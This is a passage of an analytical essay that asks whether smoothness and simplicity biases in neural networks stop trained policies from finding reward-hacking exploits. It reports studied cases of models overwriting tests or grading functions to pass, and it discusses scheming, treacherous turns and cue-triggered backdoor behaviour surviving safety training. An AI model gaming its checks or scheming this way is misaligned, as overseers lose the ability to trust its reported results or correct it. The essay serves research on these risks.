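# Smoothness bias in neural networks and whether trained policies miss narrow, exploit-like optima

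## The argument that smooth networks miss extreme strategies

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Engineers usually train one by gradient descent. They measure how far the network's outputs are from what they want, calculate which small change to each weight would reduce that error, make those changes, and repeat many thousands of times. Networks trained this way tend to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying parts, a tendency researchers call spectral bias. Among the functions that fit the data, they also tend to learn ones with short descriptions, which is called simplicity bias. "Smoothness bias" is a loose name for the two together.

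The bias matters for AI safety because many AI systems now learn from a score. An old worry in that field is that strongly optimizing a score produces strategies that score very well but that nobody wanted. People often picture such strategies as rare and peculiar, like an odd sequence of moves that crashes a video game in the player's favour. Some infer that a smooth, simple network will mostly miss them. This would give ordinary training a built-in safeguard, but it is doubtful that learning a smooth function makes a network miss such strategies.

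### Policies, proxy rewards and Goodhart's law

A policy is a trained network that maps a situation to an action, such as a board position to a move or, for a language model, a prompt to text. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces actions, partly at random, and a grader scores them without showing the policy correct answers. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make better-scoring actions more probable, and the adjusted policy produces the next round of actions. Training cannot directly reinforce an action that the policy never produces, because that action never receives a score.

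The score is nearly always a proxy for the intended goal. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) as a proxy for working code. An exploit is a strategy that scores well on the proxy reward without achieving the intended goal, and using one is called reward hacking.

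The worry is based on Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a proxy stops tracking its goal when people optimize it hard enough. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes a critical point beyond which further optimization of an imperfect proxy lowers performance on the true objective. This pattern occurred often in the paper's experiments, across a wide range of environments and reward functions.

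*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. In its setup, someone cares about a goal G(s) but can only measure a proxy M(s), and keeps the states s for which M(s) reaches some threshold. In the regressional variant, M equals G plus noise, so selecting for high M also selects for high noise. In the extremal variant, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link between M and G, as when a teacher changes students' marks without changing what they have learned. In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals makes M a worse guide to G.

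Extremal Goodhart is the variant of Goodhart's law closest to the idea of a peculiar, high-scoring strategy. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways it can happen. First, the proxy can be too simple. Someone fits a simple curve because the complicated terms are small in the range they have observed, and selection then moves to a range where those terms dominate. Second, the process itself can change at some boundary. For instance, the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a formula that was correct below it fails there.

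In *Edge instantiation*, a 2016 wiki entry, Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that for most objectives people might write down, the maximum lies at a "weird extreme" of the solution space. An AI that maximized the number of smiling faces would fill space with microscopic ones, because smaller faces allow more of them to fit. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to drive every unconstrained aspect to an extreme value. These claims are about where the maximum lies, not whether a particular learning process reaches it.

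### Searching afresh and learning in advance

In 2022 the researcher Beren Millidge distinguished direct optimization from amortized optimization. Direct optimization searches for the best action afresh in each situation. A chess engine does this when it builds a tree of possible moves from the current position and picks the best branch, and it can search deeper if given more time. Amortized optimization does the work beforehand. A network learns from many examples to output good actions, and afterward it needs only a single pass to produce one. Training takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over every later use.

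Millidge wrote the direct and amortized cases as formulas from Bayesian statistics. In the direct case, the task is to find the parameter θ for which an approximate distribution q(θ; x) differs least from the true one, p(x, θ), given a single observation x. In the amortized case, the task is to find weights φ for a function f so that f(x) is as close as possible to the known solution, on average over a dataset of observations paired with their solutions. The amortized formula includes no search for the best answer at any particular x.

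The same contrast applies to a policy. Write R(s, a) for the proxy reward of action a in situation s, and π(s) for the network's output. A direct optimizer finds, for each s, the action that maximizes R(s, a). Amortized training finds, once, the weights that maximize the average of R(s, π(s)) over the training situations. The score lost in a given situation is the amortization gap:

gap(s) = [max over a of R(s, a)] − R(s, π(s))

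In practice nobody knows the true maximum, so the first term is the best score a strong search can find in the same situation. If the smoothness argument is right, exploits account for the gap.

Millidge thought amortized agents would probably be much safer overall than direct optimizers. A direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behaviour, since a deeper search may find a completely different best move. An amortized agent depends on how well its network generalizes from the training data, and current networks do not generalize reliably far outside it. Extra computation makes the network fit the solutions in that data more closely. If harmful behaviour is unlikely in those solutions, a closer fit makes the agent safer, and the main remaining danger is misgeneralization. He also expected progress to follow the scaling laws of generative models,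 with steeply diminishing returns, which would make sudden jumps in capability less likely.

His caveats have become more relevant since. He noted that training might produce a network that searches internally, because search is the best way to solve some problems. He thought this was hard for current networks because each pass has a fixed number of steps, but he didn't rule it out. A search could also run over many passes, with each output used as input to the next, and he called step-by-step reasoning in language models a very basic form of direct optimization. He guessed that advanced systems would be hybrids.

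Many language models now search for a solution while answering. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes models trained with a large amount of reinforcement learning that do better when they spend more computation on each answer, through longer chains of reasoning or several sampled responses. Such a model may learn a habit of searching rather than particular strategies. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* raises the concern that imperfect rewards on some fraction of tasks would reinforce thinking about the limits of the evaluation, and that this thinking would carry over to new tasks. The habit could be general and smooth even if the exploit the model finds on a given task is very peculiar.

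Millidge's second formula also assumes a dataset of solutions, but in reinforcement learning the policy generates its own data. Millidge himself notes in *Preliminary Thoughts On Reward Hacking* (2025) that a model that only learns to predict human text stays near human behaviour, while repeated interaction with an environment can take a policy far from it. Once the policy finds an exploit and is rewarded for it, the exploit becomes part of the data, so fitting the data more closely makes the policy use the exploit more.

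### The premises

The smoothness argument, as given here, combines steps from several authors:

1. The strategies that Goodhart arguments warn about are narrow and rare. (A narrow optimum is a high-reward strategy whose reward disappears under small changes to the actions.)
2. Networks learn smooth and simple functions first.
3. Training ends before the network has learned the narrow strategies.
4. So trained policies underfit the extremes of the proxy reward, and the exploits stay in the amortization gap.

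Suppose a network's output typically misses the ideal action by some distance e. If a reward peak is much wider than e, the policy still gets almost all of the reward, but if the peak is much narrower than e, it gets none. An imprecise policy therefore gets less reward from narrow peaks than from broad ones, and training reinforces the actions that earn reward.

In *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart*, an online discussion among AI safety researchers, one contributor compared gradient descent to water running downhill. Water starting at a random point in the United States is far more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, even though Death Valley is lower, because a huge network of slopes leads to the river. The contributor applied this to an AI that designs rockets for human approval. Working rockets probably have many almost-working neighbours, while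 a rocket whose shape spells out a convincing message to the evaluator is more easily spoiled by small changes, so local search should mostly find real rockets. The contributor allowed that rockets might be so finicky that almost-working ones are rarer than convincing messages, but still expected gradient descent to do relatively better. Another participant replied that a narrow peak can have a broad base, in which case gradient descent will climb it readily, while random sampling will hardly ever land on it.

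Two participants tested this experimentally. They trained a small network on random data to represent the true objective, and a second network on 50 points from the first to represent the proxy. They then optimized points on the proxy for 50 gradient-based steps and compared them with random points that had equal proxy scores. The optimized points did worse on the true objective. When the participants trained the proxy to match the slopes of the true objective instead of its values, the optimized points did better. So local search gave no general protection, and the outcome depended on how the proxy was wrong. The experiment optimized points directly rather than through a policy, so it is more relevant to the Mississippi image than to amortized agents.

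Millidge's 2025 essay comes closest to a full statement of the argument, though it refers to simplicity instead of smoothness, and it also contains the rebuttal. He sorts reward hacks by complexity, roughly the length of the shortest description of the resulting policy. A high-complexity hack might be a weird sequence of twitches in an Atari game that overflows a memory buffer in the emulator and yields a massive score. The sequence can't be compressed and almost certainly works in no other game. Such hacks are "spiky", resemble overfitting, and go against the network's simplicity bias, so he expected larger models with more varied training to converge on them less often.

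Millidge's example of a low-complexity hack is a coding agent that finds the test file and edits it so that the tests always pass. The bias favours this exploit because the rule is short and works almost everywhere, since almost every coding environment has tests. If cheating is simpler than solving the problem and scores as well, the honest policy is only "metastable", meaning that it lasts until enough exploration dislodges it. In a footnote, Millidge says he was not very concerned about reward hacking at first because he had not realized that this class of hacks existed, and that the Atari experience had misled him.

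A hack's class depends on the task, because the hack is compared with the policy the designers wanted. Writing quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, is probably easier than any elaborate deception of the grader. As tasks get harder, cheating becomes easier relative to doing the task as intended.

By August 2026, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), Millidge classed the current hacks of frontier models firmly as simple and generalizing. He still allowed for exploits that training never reaches. A Go program could in theory win by hacking the computer it runs on, but this strategy can be so far from normal Go play that training effectively cannot reach it. An agent trained on breaking into systems is much closer to finding a way out of its own test environment. He was pessimistic about the trend, because longer tasks offer more possible hacks and stronger optimizers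 explore more of them.

The first premise also has a weakness, which is that Yudkowsky's extremes need not be narrow. In another of his examples, an agent has to fill a cauldron, its score rises with the amount of water, and it floods the workplace. Because the score keeps rising from four buckets to four thousand, gradient descent could lead a smooth policy to that extreme without the policy having to be precise.

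### Four things that "sharp" can mean

"Spiky in the loss landscape" is a loose phrase, and "sharp", "narrow" and "extreme" are no tighter in other hands. At least four properties hide in them:

- The right action changes quickly with the input. This is the property that spectral bias concerns.
- The reward peak is narrow over actions: in a fixed situation, a slightly different action earns nothing. This depends on the environment and the grader, whatever the network.
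- The starting policy rarely samples the strategy. Its propensity, meaning how often the policy produces the exploit before reward training starts, is low. With 18 joystick actions to choose from at random, an exact sequence of ten comes up about once in 3.6 trillion attempts.
- The solution is sharp in weight space, so that small changes to the network's weights ruin it.

The first premise concerns the width of the peak over actions, the second is mostly about how fast the policy's output changes with its input, and the third relies heavily on propensity. The conclusion follows only if these properties occur together, and there is no general reason why they should. A constant function is the smoothest function there is, and it can hit an arbitrarily narrow peak if the peak sits at the same action in every situation. For example, a master password fails if one character is wrong, yet the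 rule "always type this password" does not depend on the input.

A coding agent that overwrites its tests on every task follows a rule that is constant as a function of the input. Honest coding is much less smooth, since a small change in the problem statement can call for a quite different program. The exploit is also fairly broad over actions, because many differently worded replacement tests would pass, and the correct program may well be the narrower target. However, the propensity to use the exploit can still be close to zero. None of this establishes whether the solution is sharp in weight space, which would have to be tested by perturbing the weights.

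*Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to prevent reward hacking, describes a real case in which a strategy with almost no initial presence took over despite any smoothness bias the network had. A language model could overwrite the function that evaluated its code. The base model and a model trained without the loophole both hacked in about 0% of responses on the evaluation tasks. After training with the loophole and no countermeasure, the model hacked in about 79% of responses. In another 14%, it gave a correct answer and also tried to override the evaluation, so about 93% of responses contained the attempt. Towards the end of some runs, responses that combined a correct answer with an attempted hack gave way to pure hacks, as the model unlearned how to solve the problem.

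In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, this exploit belongs under the "cobra effect", named after the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The agent sets the metric directly and leaves the goal untouched, which they call metric manipulation, and it does so under an incentive that the designers created. The exploit is therefore hardly a case of extremal Goodhart, and an argument about narrow extremes does not apply to it.

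Suppose instead that the grader has a bug and passes any program that returns nothing whenever the correct output is an empty list. To exploit the bug without losing reward elsewhere, a policy must write real solutions on nearly all tasks and switch abruptly on the few where the bug applies, which may differ from their neighbours by a word or two. This policy is sharp in the input, and spectral bias gives some reason to expect a network to learn it late. But the exploit is very broad over actions, because countless useless programs qualify. Its propensity could even be high, since a weak model will often return nothing by mistake. The smoothness argument fits this exploit better than the other coding exploit, but a policy could still collect the reward from the start of training.

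### What each premise would need

To test the first premise, researchers would need an inventory of real exploits and a measure of each one's width, found by varying the actions slightly and recording how often they still earn the reward. They would need the same measurement for the intended solutions, because a policy too imprecise to find narrow exploits will also miss narrow intended solutions. Collections of anecdotes are a poor substitute because people are more likely to write down the odd cases.

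Evidence for the second premise has to come from pretrained language models that learn from reward on their own samples, because networks fitted to a fixed dataset from scratch may learn in a different order. It also has to use the relevant notion of smoothness. Two prompts that differ in one word can be far apart in the network's internal representation, and the network may then easily produce very different outputs for them.

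The third premise is about timing, so testing it requires the onset of known exploits (the training step at which each takes hold) and some idea of how onset changes with longer runs and larger batches. One run is not enough; *Steering RL Training* stresses that multiple random seeds were critical to judging its countermeasures. Testing also requires measuring the model's propensity to exploit, which is hard when that propensity is low. The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate it by importance sampling, which makes exploits more frequent in the sample and then corrects for the distortion. The group fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits and used the copy's written reasoning to start the original model's answers. Early in training, the method still underestimated absolute exploit rates by orders of magnitude.

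EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many variations of reinforcement learning in which models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers explicitly prompted them to look for hacks. Prompting changes what a policy samples but not its architecture, so the difference it made suggests that the obstacle was a low propensity to hack more than an inability of the network to represent the exploit. The slow learning therefore supports the third premise less than it first appears to.

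Testing the conclusion requires comparing the trained policy with a strong search on the same situations and the same proxy reward. The RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture on training language models from human feedback, describes reinforcement learning as a very strong optimizer that extracts all the available reward from the environment. Taken literally, this would make the amortization gap zero. A large gap would contradict the lecture's description but would not be enough to establish the smoothness argument, since a weak policy also leaves a large gap. Researchers would also have to show that what the search found and the policy missed consists more of exploits than of ordinary skill, and that the policy keeps missing it as training continues.

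## Theory of learning: which functions networks fit first

The second premise of the smoothness argument, that networks learn smooth and simple functions first, has more theory behind it than the other premises. Most of that theory concerns supervised learning, where every training input comes with its correct output. Reinforcement learning provides only scores, so the results apply loosely to policies. They are still useful because they describe how quickly networks learn different functions. The theory mostly supports the view that networks learn exploits late rather than never, and these two cases call for different precautions.

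### Spectral bias

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) gave the bias its name in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a six-layer network to fit a curve that was the sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies of 5, 10 and so on up to 50. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest, so training was not simply removing the largest errors first. They also shifted the weights of a trained network in random directions. This disrupted the high-frequency waves much more than the low-frequency ones, which suggests that a network needs finely tuned weights to express high frequencies.

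The standard explanation uses an idealization called the neural tangent kernel. Let f(x) be the network's output on input x, and let r_j be its error on training example j, meaning the output minus the correct answer. Gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, changes the weights θ by

Δθ = −η Σ_j r_j ∇f(x_j)

Here ∇f(x_j) is a list of slopes, one per weight, that give the change in the output on x_j for a small change in that weight. A step that corrects example j also moves the output on every other example. Multiplying Δθ by the slopes for example i gives the change in its error:

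Δr_i = −η Σ_j K(x_i, x_j) r_j, where K(x_i, x_j) = ∇f(x_i) · ∇f(x_j)

The function K is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the same weights push both outputs in the same direction, so that correcting one shifts the other as well. In an ordinary network K changes during training. In an infinitely wide one each weight barely moves, K stays fixed, and the equation has an exact solution, which Li and Pathak (2021), in *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features*, write as

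r(t) = exp(−ηKt) r(0)

When K is fixed, certain patterns of error across the training examples keep their shape and only shrink. These are the eigenvectors of K (eigenfunctions, if the examples are dense enough to fill the input space), and each has an eigenvalue λ that sets its speed. If c(0) is the amount of one such pattern in the error at the start, the amount left after training for time t is

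c(t) = c(0) · exp(−ηλt)

For inputs spread evenly over a circle or sphere, the patterns are waves, and their eigenvalues λ fall as frequency rises. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020) gives λ as about 1/κ^d for a wave of frequency κ, where d is the number of input coordinates. Learning time is proportional to 1/λ, so it grows roughly as κ^d.

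For inputs on an ordinary sphere, d is 3 and λ falls as the cube of the frequency, so a component of frequency 10 takes 1,000 times as long to learn as a component of frequency 1. If training removes 99% of the low-frequency component's error in 100 steps, it removes less than 0.5% of the high-frequency component's error in that time and takes 100,000 steps to remove 99%. On a circle, where λ falls as the square of the frequency, the high-frequency component takes 10,000 steps. With ten input coordinates, the formula gives a ratio of ten billion between the two learning times.

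The exponential also explains why amplitude mattered so little in the sine-wave experiment. Making a component ten times as large adds a fixed amount, about 2.3/(ηλ), to the time needed to bring its error down to a given level. Raising its frequency lowers λ, and the whole time grows in proportion to 1/λ.

All of this assumes evenly spread data. Basri and colleagues find that the time needed to learn a function at a given point is also inversely proportional to the density of the data there. In their example, half of the input range had plenty of data and the other half had little. The network took 40 epochs (passes through the training data) to fit the slowly varying part of the curve in the sparse half, and by then it had already fitted most of the rapidly varying part in the dense half. A network could therefore easily learn a complicated exploit on a very common type of task before it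 becomes competent at a rare one.

Occasionally λ is exactly zero, and the network never learns the component. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that in two-layer networks without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), the eigenvalues of all odd frequencies from 3 upward are zero. In experiments, such networks could not fit these waves even on the training data. Adding bias terms removed this limit. The smoothness argument would need a hard limit of this kind, but this one is specific to one architecture.

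Researchers disagree about how far to trust the idealization. Basri and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that it requires unrealistically wide networks, and that kernel models still somewhat underperform ordinary ones. Li and Pathak say it diverges from real behaviour in some cases, particularly in deep networks for images, but has been very good at predicting the direction of effects. The predicted order in which networks fit functions deserves more confidence than the exponents.

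One part of the derivation still holds in reinforcement learning, because it requires only a small step, not a fixed target. An update that makes an action more probable in one situation also changes the policy in other situations, to the extent that K links them. This smoothness speeds up the adoption of an exploit that works in all of them. It delays an exploit that works in one situation but fails in the neighbouring ones, because updates from those neighbouring situations also lower the exploit's probability where it works.

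### Too smooth, or not smooth enough

In *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022) ran the closest test of spectral bias in reinforcement learning. They studied value functions, which give the total future reward an agent can expect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Many algorithms train a network to estimate this function and then use it to choose actions.

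The toy problem has simple rules. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward equals the state. Each of the two actions maps the current state to a new one using a randomly drawn zigzag line with ten kinks. The value function is still very jagged, because looking several moves ahead means applying the zigzags repeatedly, each to the result of the last. The further ahead the agent looked, the more of the value function lay at high frequencies.

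A four-layer network trained for 400 epochs badly underfitted this function, both when it learned partly from its own earlier estimates and when the researchers trained it directly on the true values. A twelve-layer network did no better. The original four-layer network fitted well after 2,000 epochs, so the underfitting was due to too little training.

Fourier features also made the fit possible without the extra training time. A network with Fourier features first computes sine waves of its inputs at a range of frequencies, then feeds them to the ordinary layers. An output that varies quickly with the raw input can vary slowly with these new inputs, which raises the eigenvalues of the high frequencies. With this change, the four-layer network fitted the toy function perfectly at 400 epochs. On two simulated walking and running tasks, networks with Fourier features matched the ordinary network's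 performance with a quarter as many updates on one task and a sixth as many on the other.

That last result counts against relying on spectral bias as a safeguard. Yang and colleagues describe their fix as a one-line code change, and it improved performance. Developers therefore have ordinary commercial reasons to weaken the bias wherever it lowers reward.

Li and Pathak used nearly the same technique for the opposite purpose. They added random noise to the correct values for a small gridworld (a maze-like board of squares) and trained networks on the result. The plain network fitted the noise, while a network with Fourier features tuned toward low frequencies ignored nearly all of it and recovered the true values. They mention networks blurring fine detail in computer graphics, where inputs have only three to five dimensions. But for ordinary networks in reinforcement learning, they consider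 the fall in eigenvalues "rather slow", so the networks also learn unwanted medium and high frequencies.

Yang and colleagues openly disagree with this and think the main problem is that networks underfit real signal. Each side has a supporting experiment, and the experiments are compatible, since a network can be too smooth for one target after 400 epochs and not smooth enough for another. But the smoothness argument depends on networks being reliably too smooth, and the gridworld is a counterexample. Neither experiment shows what a policy would do with the values. With two actions, an error in the values matters only where it changes which action looks better.

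Both experiments fit the view that spectral bias affects which functions a network learns first and how much training they need, but doesn't limit what it can eventually learn. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) supports this view theoretically, finding that wider networks can learn more of the high-frequency components, though slowly.

Arbitrary-looking functions can also take much less training than the sphere formula suggests. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the photographs in CIFAR10, a standard image collection. The networks memorized the random labels in not much more time than they needed to learn the correct ones. A likely reason is that photographs are far apart in a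 space with thousands of dimensions, so a function can give neighbouring pictures unrelated labels without oscillating very fast between them. If the situations in a policy's training are similarly far apart, the policy could learn arbitrary-looking behaviour almost as quickly as regular behaviour.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias concerns the length of a function's shortest description. The usual account starts from the map between a network's weight settings and the functions they compute. Many settings give the same function, and some functions come from vastly more settings than others.

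Valle Pérez and colleagues measured this in a network small enough to count. It had seven binary inputs and one binary output, so a function is just a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. They drew random weights up to ten billion times and recorded which function came out. If all functions were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead some came up again and again, and all of those were simple. Extending the fitted curve to functions too rare to observe, they estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The pattern agrees with an upper bound from information theory:

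P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·C(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights produce f, C(f) is the description length of f as estimated by a compression algorithm, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f.

A learner needs a strong bias of this kind because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. There are about 2^C functions of complexity C, so a learner that chose uniformly among those that fit its data would nearly always choose a complex one and do badly on new inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found that in a standard network P(f) falls with complexity at a rate that roughly cancels the growth in the number of functions. When they weakened the bias by starting from larger random weights, trained networks made many more mistakes on simple targets. Both versions did poorly on very complex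 targets.

They also give a formula for which function training should reach. If the network fits its training data perfectly, then

P(f | data) = P(f) / P(data) for every f that fits the data, and 0 for every other f

In the small networks tested, the formula predicted the main features of what gradient descent found. Among the functions that fit the data, it assigns the most probability to those that take up the most weight space, regardless of what the designers intended.

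Reward training does not fit labels, but if earning full reward is treated as fitting the data, an honest coding agent and one that always overwrites its tests are both candidates. The formula then gives an idea of how strongly simplicity bias could favour overwriting, which is a much shorter rule. If a equals 1 and probabilities are near the bound, a function with a description 20 bits shorter is about a million times as likely.

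One weakness of this transfer is that P(f) describes a network with random weights, while a language model begins reward training with weights that already encode a great deal of programming. Relative to those weights, "write a sorting function" may be a very short description. The model's early behaviour depends on what it already does, and the formula gives little information about how quickly training moves from one candidate to another.

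A bias toward simplicity also matters only when choosing between functions that fit equally well. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the training objective that rewarded a network for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. They usually lay close, in weight space, to the good networks that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope cite the experiment to show how reliably gradient descent avoids nearby bad solutions. It also shows that gradient descent reaches those solutions when the objective rewards them, and an exploit by definition earns a high proxy reward.

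The source of the bias may determine whether it would survive a change from labels to rewards. If simple functions just occupy more of weight space, the bias belongs to the architecture and should persist under most training methods. If it comes from how gradient descent moves, a different objective could change it. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, lean toward the first explanation. They estimated how much of weight space behaves almost identically to a given trained network. For a small language model, the chance that random weights would land in that region was about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Networks that had overfitted occupied smaller regions than networks that generalized well. The regions also shrank as language model training went on, which means longer training produced more complex functions.

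*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared gradient descent with picking at random among all the weight settings that fit the training data. Gradient descent generalized better with 30 training images, but its advantage generally shrank with 300 and then 600, so the architecture seems to account for more of the generalization as data increases. The largest network tested had about 152,000 weights, each restricted to two values, so applying the result to a language model is guesswork.

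### Functions that depend on every bit

A function can have a very short description without being at all smooth. The standard example is parity, the task of saying whether a string of ones and zeros contains an even number of ones. The rule fits in a sentence, yet flipping any one bit reverses the answer. The two preferences grouped under "smoothness bias", for short descriptions and for smooth functions, therefore lead to opposite predictions about how easily a network will learn parity. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the lack of smoothness has often mattered more. Researchers have repeatedly found that transformers learn parity badly and that what they learn on short strings fails on longer ones.

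Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this through average sensitivity. For a yes-or-no function, this is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all possible inputs. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes sensitivity as the counterpart of smoothness for discrete inputs. With 100 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 100. Majority vote has an average sensitivity of about 8, because a single flip matters only when the vote is close. Copying the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1, and transformers learn it easily.

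The difficulty arises because a transformer's attention layers take weighted averages over positions in the input. If an average covers n positions about equally, flipping one bit changes it by an amount of order 1/n, and later layers must magnify that difference enough to reverse the answer. Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, can do this when the values are very close together, but it also magnifies the effect of any small change in the weights.

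Hahn and Rofin prove a theorem linking sensitivity to the input with sharpness in weight space, for transformers that are wide enough for their depth. They perturb the weights in a random direction and measure the mean squared change in the output. However small the perturbation, this change stays above roughly the function's average sensitivity divided by 2n, where n is the input length, once the inputs are long enough. For parity the bound is one half, so even a tiny perturbation changes the output substantially. Sharpness in the input therefore implies sharpness in weight space for functions as sensitive as parity. For majority vote and first-bit copying, the bound falls toward zero as the inputs get longer, so the theorem doesn't rule out solutions that are flat in weight space.

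They add that the effect disappears when the model has a scratchpad, where it can write down intermediate results. The model can then read one bit at a time, combine it with the parity so far, and write down the new value. Each step depends on only two bits, however long the string is. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, bound the gap between error on the training data and error on new strings. Their bound grows linearly with the length of the string when the model writes out its steps, and exponentially when it doesn't. The result assumes an idealized learner that finds solutions at least as flat as one the researchers built by hand.

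In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained with a chain of steps computed parity correctly every time, at every length tested from 8 to 256 bits. Erasing the chain reduced their accuracy to between 49% and 51%, which is no better than guessing.

How hard a function is to learn in one pass also depends on how the network is trained. In the same work, models without a chain solved parity in 15 of 18 runs when they received dense supervision, a richer training signal than the final answer alone. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes another method, in which training starts with the steps written out as a tree of two-bit parities and gradually replaces them with blank padding, so that the network has to carry out the steps internally.

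Finding the intermediate steps without help remains hard. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that, for a broad class of simple networks, learning the parity of k hidden bits among d takes at least on the order of d^(k−1) training steps. With 100 bits, that is about 10,000 steps for three hidden bits and 10 billion for six. Revealing one intermediate result lowers k by one and so divides this minimum by 100. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) likewise notes that researchers expect learning parity alone to require exponential resources, whereas learning is efficient when the examples include the intermediate computations. Without such guidance, reinforcement learning can reward a correct chain of steps only after the model produces one by chance, so the difficulty is one of exploration.

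Parity is a worst case for learning an exploit. If using an exploit depended on the exact combination of hundreds of details, it would be very hard to learn in one pass, and spectral bias would offer real protection against it. Few exploits seem likely to have that form. More often the condition is a single feature, such as whether the test file is writable, which resembles copying the first bit. A model that reasons in writing before it acts can also check a complicated condition one step at a time.

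### Is a sudden change of behaviour high-frequency?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope use spectral bias to argue that training should be unlikely to produce a scheming AI, one that pretends to share its developers' aims while it pursues others. The fear is that such a system would behave well as long as its developers could correct it, then change course once it judged that it could succeed (a "treacherous turn"). Belrose and Pope note that networks favour functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues that it is no longer in a test. The argument takes up two sentences in a list of brief considerations, and they promised a fuller treatment later.

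This argument has the same structure as the smoothness argument about exploits, and it also leaves unclear what "smooth" refers to. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, repeated it as an example of how knowing a network's biases might help, if someone could determine that a given behaviour is high-frequency. A commenter on the article objected that nobody knows how to determine this, because frequency is a low-level concept and there is no obvious way to build something like deception out of low-frequency pieces and check whether the result is still low-frequency. The commenter thought rival claims that maximizing some goal has a short description length were about as vague.

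The objection is sound, though researchers can measure frequency in some real networks. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021) measured it in image classifiers and found that accurate ones vary slowly within each class of image and quickly between classes. A good classifier thus already behaves uniformly on each side of a boundary and switches abruptly at it, as a treacherous turn requires. Rahaman and colleagues also found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a surface with a complicated shape, so a function's frequency in terms of raw inputs can be a poor guide to how hard it is to learn.

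Whether a treacherous turn counts as high-frequency depends on the measure. Average sensitivity is the number of cues that would each change a policy's behaviour if flipped, averaged over all combinations of cues. A policy that sees 20 yes-or-no cues and misbehaves only if all 20 are present is sensitive to every cue at that point, but for almost every other combination, flipping one cue changes nothing. Its average sensitivity is 40/2^20, or about 0.00004, compared with 20 for parity. By this measure the treacherous policy is almost as smooth as one that never misbehaves. A policy that misbehaves in response to one unmistakable cue has an average sensitivity of 1, well within what transformers learn easily. The turn is high-frequency only under a measure restricted to the boundary, and the theorems about what transformers find hard use the average.

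Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming the essay criticizes, raised a related difficulty in his reply to it. He was willing to believe that training has biases that count against schemers, and he wanted to hear which ones. One candidate is that training favours models that behave similarly in training and afterwards. But a schemer pursues the same goal in both settings, so in that sense it does not change at all. Another candidate is simplicity, and there he worried that the bias might favour schemers, since they can have simpler goals. (He also thought that the extra reasoning that scheming requires probably counts for more than the simplicity of the goal.)

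Safety researchers have also trained models to misbehave on a particular cue and found that in large models this conditional behaviour can survive later safety training. They disagree about whether behaviour trained in on purpose is evidence about similar behaviour that might arise on its own. These experiments resemble the learning of exploits more closely than the learning of scheming, because training with a flawed grader rewards the exploit directly, much as the researchers rewarded the misbehaviour.

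## Theory of reward search: when training can climb a narrow peak

Spectral bias concerns how quickly a network can fit a given target. In reinforcement learning the policy has no target, only scores for the actions it sampled, so it can miss a good strategy that its network could represent. Another body of theory mostly leaves out the network and covers what a policy that acts partly at random can learn from scores. This theory supports the smoothness argument better than spectral bias does, because such policies do miss some narrow peaks. But they miss them because of the policy's noise and the rarity of certain samples, both of which developers can change.

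### Noise blurs the reward

A robot's action can be a list of numbers, such as the forces on its joints. Typically the network outputs an average action μ, and the policy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number before acting. Training raises the average score of these noisy actions, so it climbs a blurred version of the reward, in which the value at each point is a weighted average of the rewards around it.

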